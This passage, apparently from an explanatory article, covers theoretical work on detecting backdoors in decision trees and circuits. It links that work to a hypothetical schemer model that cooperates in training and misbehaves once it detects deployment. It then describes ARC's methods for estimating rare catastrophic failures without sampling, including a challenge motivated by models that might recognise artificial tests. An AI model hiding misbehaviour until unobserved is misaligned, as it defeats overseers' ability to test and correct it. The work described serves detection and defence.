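Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and never checks the same bit twice on one path, and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one, the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. These inputs have probability at least $2^{-(a+b)}$, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. Unless the trigger reached an unusually deep leaf in the original tree, it reaches depth 20 or more in the altered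 one. The defender can measure this depth by evaluating the altered tree once on the input, without any other examples.

For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of these is that programs can be *obfuscated*, meaning scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An efficient defender then does essentially no better than a coin toss, even when the two functions differ on a single input out of $2^n$. The VC dimension of this class grows only polynomially with $n$, so $d\varepsilon$ is tiny and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Under these assumptions, a small $d\varepsilon$ therefore does not guarantee that an efficient defender can win.

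Christiano and colleagues intended the game as an analogy for a model that, like Carlsmith's schemer, cooperates in training and misbehaves when it detects that training is over. The original function corresponds to a cooperative model, and the trigger to an input on which a deceptive model misbehaves. They note that the analogy fails for the random trigger, because a deceptive model need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. A defence based on relearning is also less reassuring if learning produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its output, as the check on leaf depth does.

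### Estimating rare failures from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where that work began, is now trying to estimate how often a model fails without first observing a failure in a sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by one of its researchers, proposes that developers watch training and record each structure as it forms in the weights. An algorithm would use this record to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and further training would lower that estimate. Watching training is meant to get around obfuscation, because a structure that is unrecognisable in the finished network may be visible while it forms.

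ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, so finding one by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million. However, this estimate is reliable only if the conditions are in fact independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

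ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every type of network, some algorithm can estimate a particular network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time, given a short enough explanation of that network's structure. The algorithm must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If its starting estimate is 0 and it finds an output of 1 on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs, it should raise the estimate only to $100/2^n$ unless the explanation justifies a higher one. ARC has not formally defined this requirement.

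The most concrete progress so far is for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. If a ReLU unit receives two independent standard normal inputs with weights 3 and 4, its weighted sum is normal with standard deviation 5. Its average output is therefore

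$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99,$$

which nobody needs to run the unit to find out. In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks a series of corrections called *cumulants*. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for random networks of fixed depth with polynomial units, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the required accuracy is strict enough. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, its advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

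The method did especially well on rare events. With a computing budget equal to about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700. The method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about two in a million.

Trained networks are a much harder case, because training creates structure that the calculation for random weights leaves out. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary SGD. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

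ARC has also made the random case a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that a highly intelligent system might recognise that a test is artificial, so even a huge number of tests could miss the failures that matter. The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* set a deadline of 17 October 2026.

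The rest of the plan is at an earlier stage. Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, do not follow a known formula, and ARC has only begun to work out how to handle them. The plan also needs a precise definition of the behaviour to be avoided. ARC acknowledges in its essay that it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning a record of training into a better estimate.
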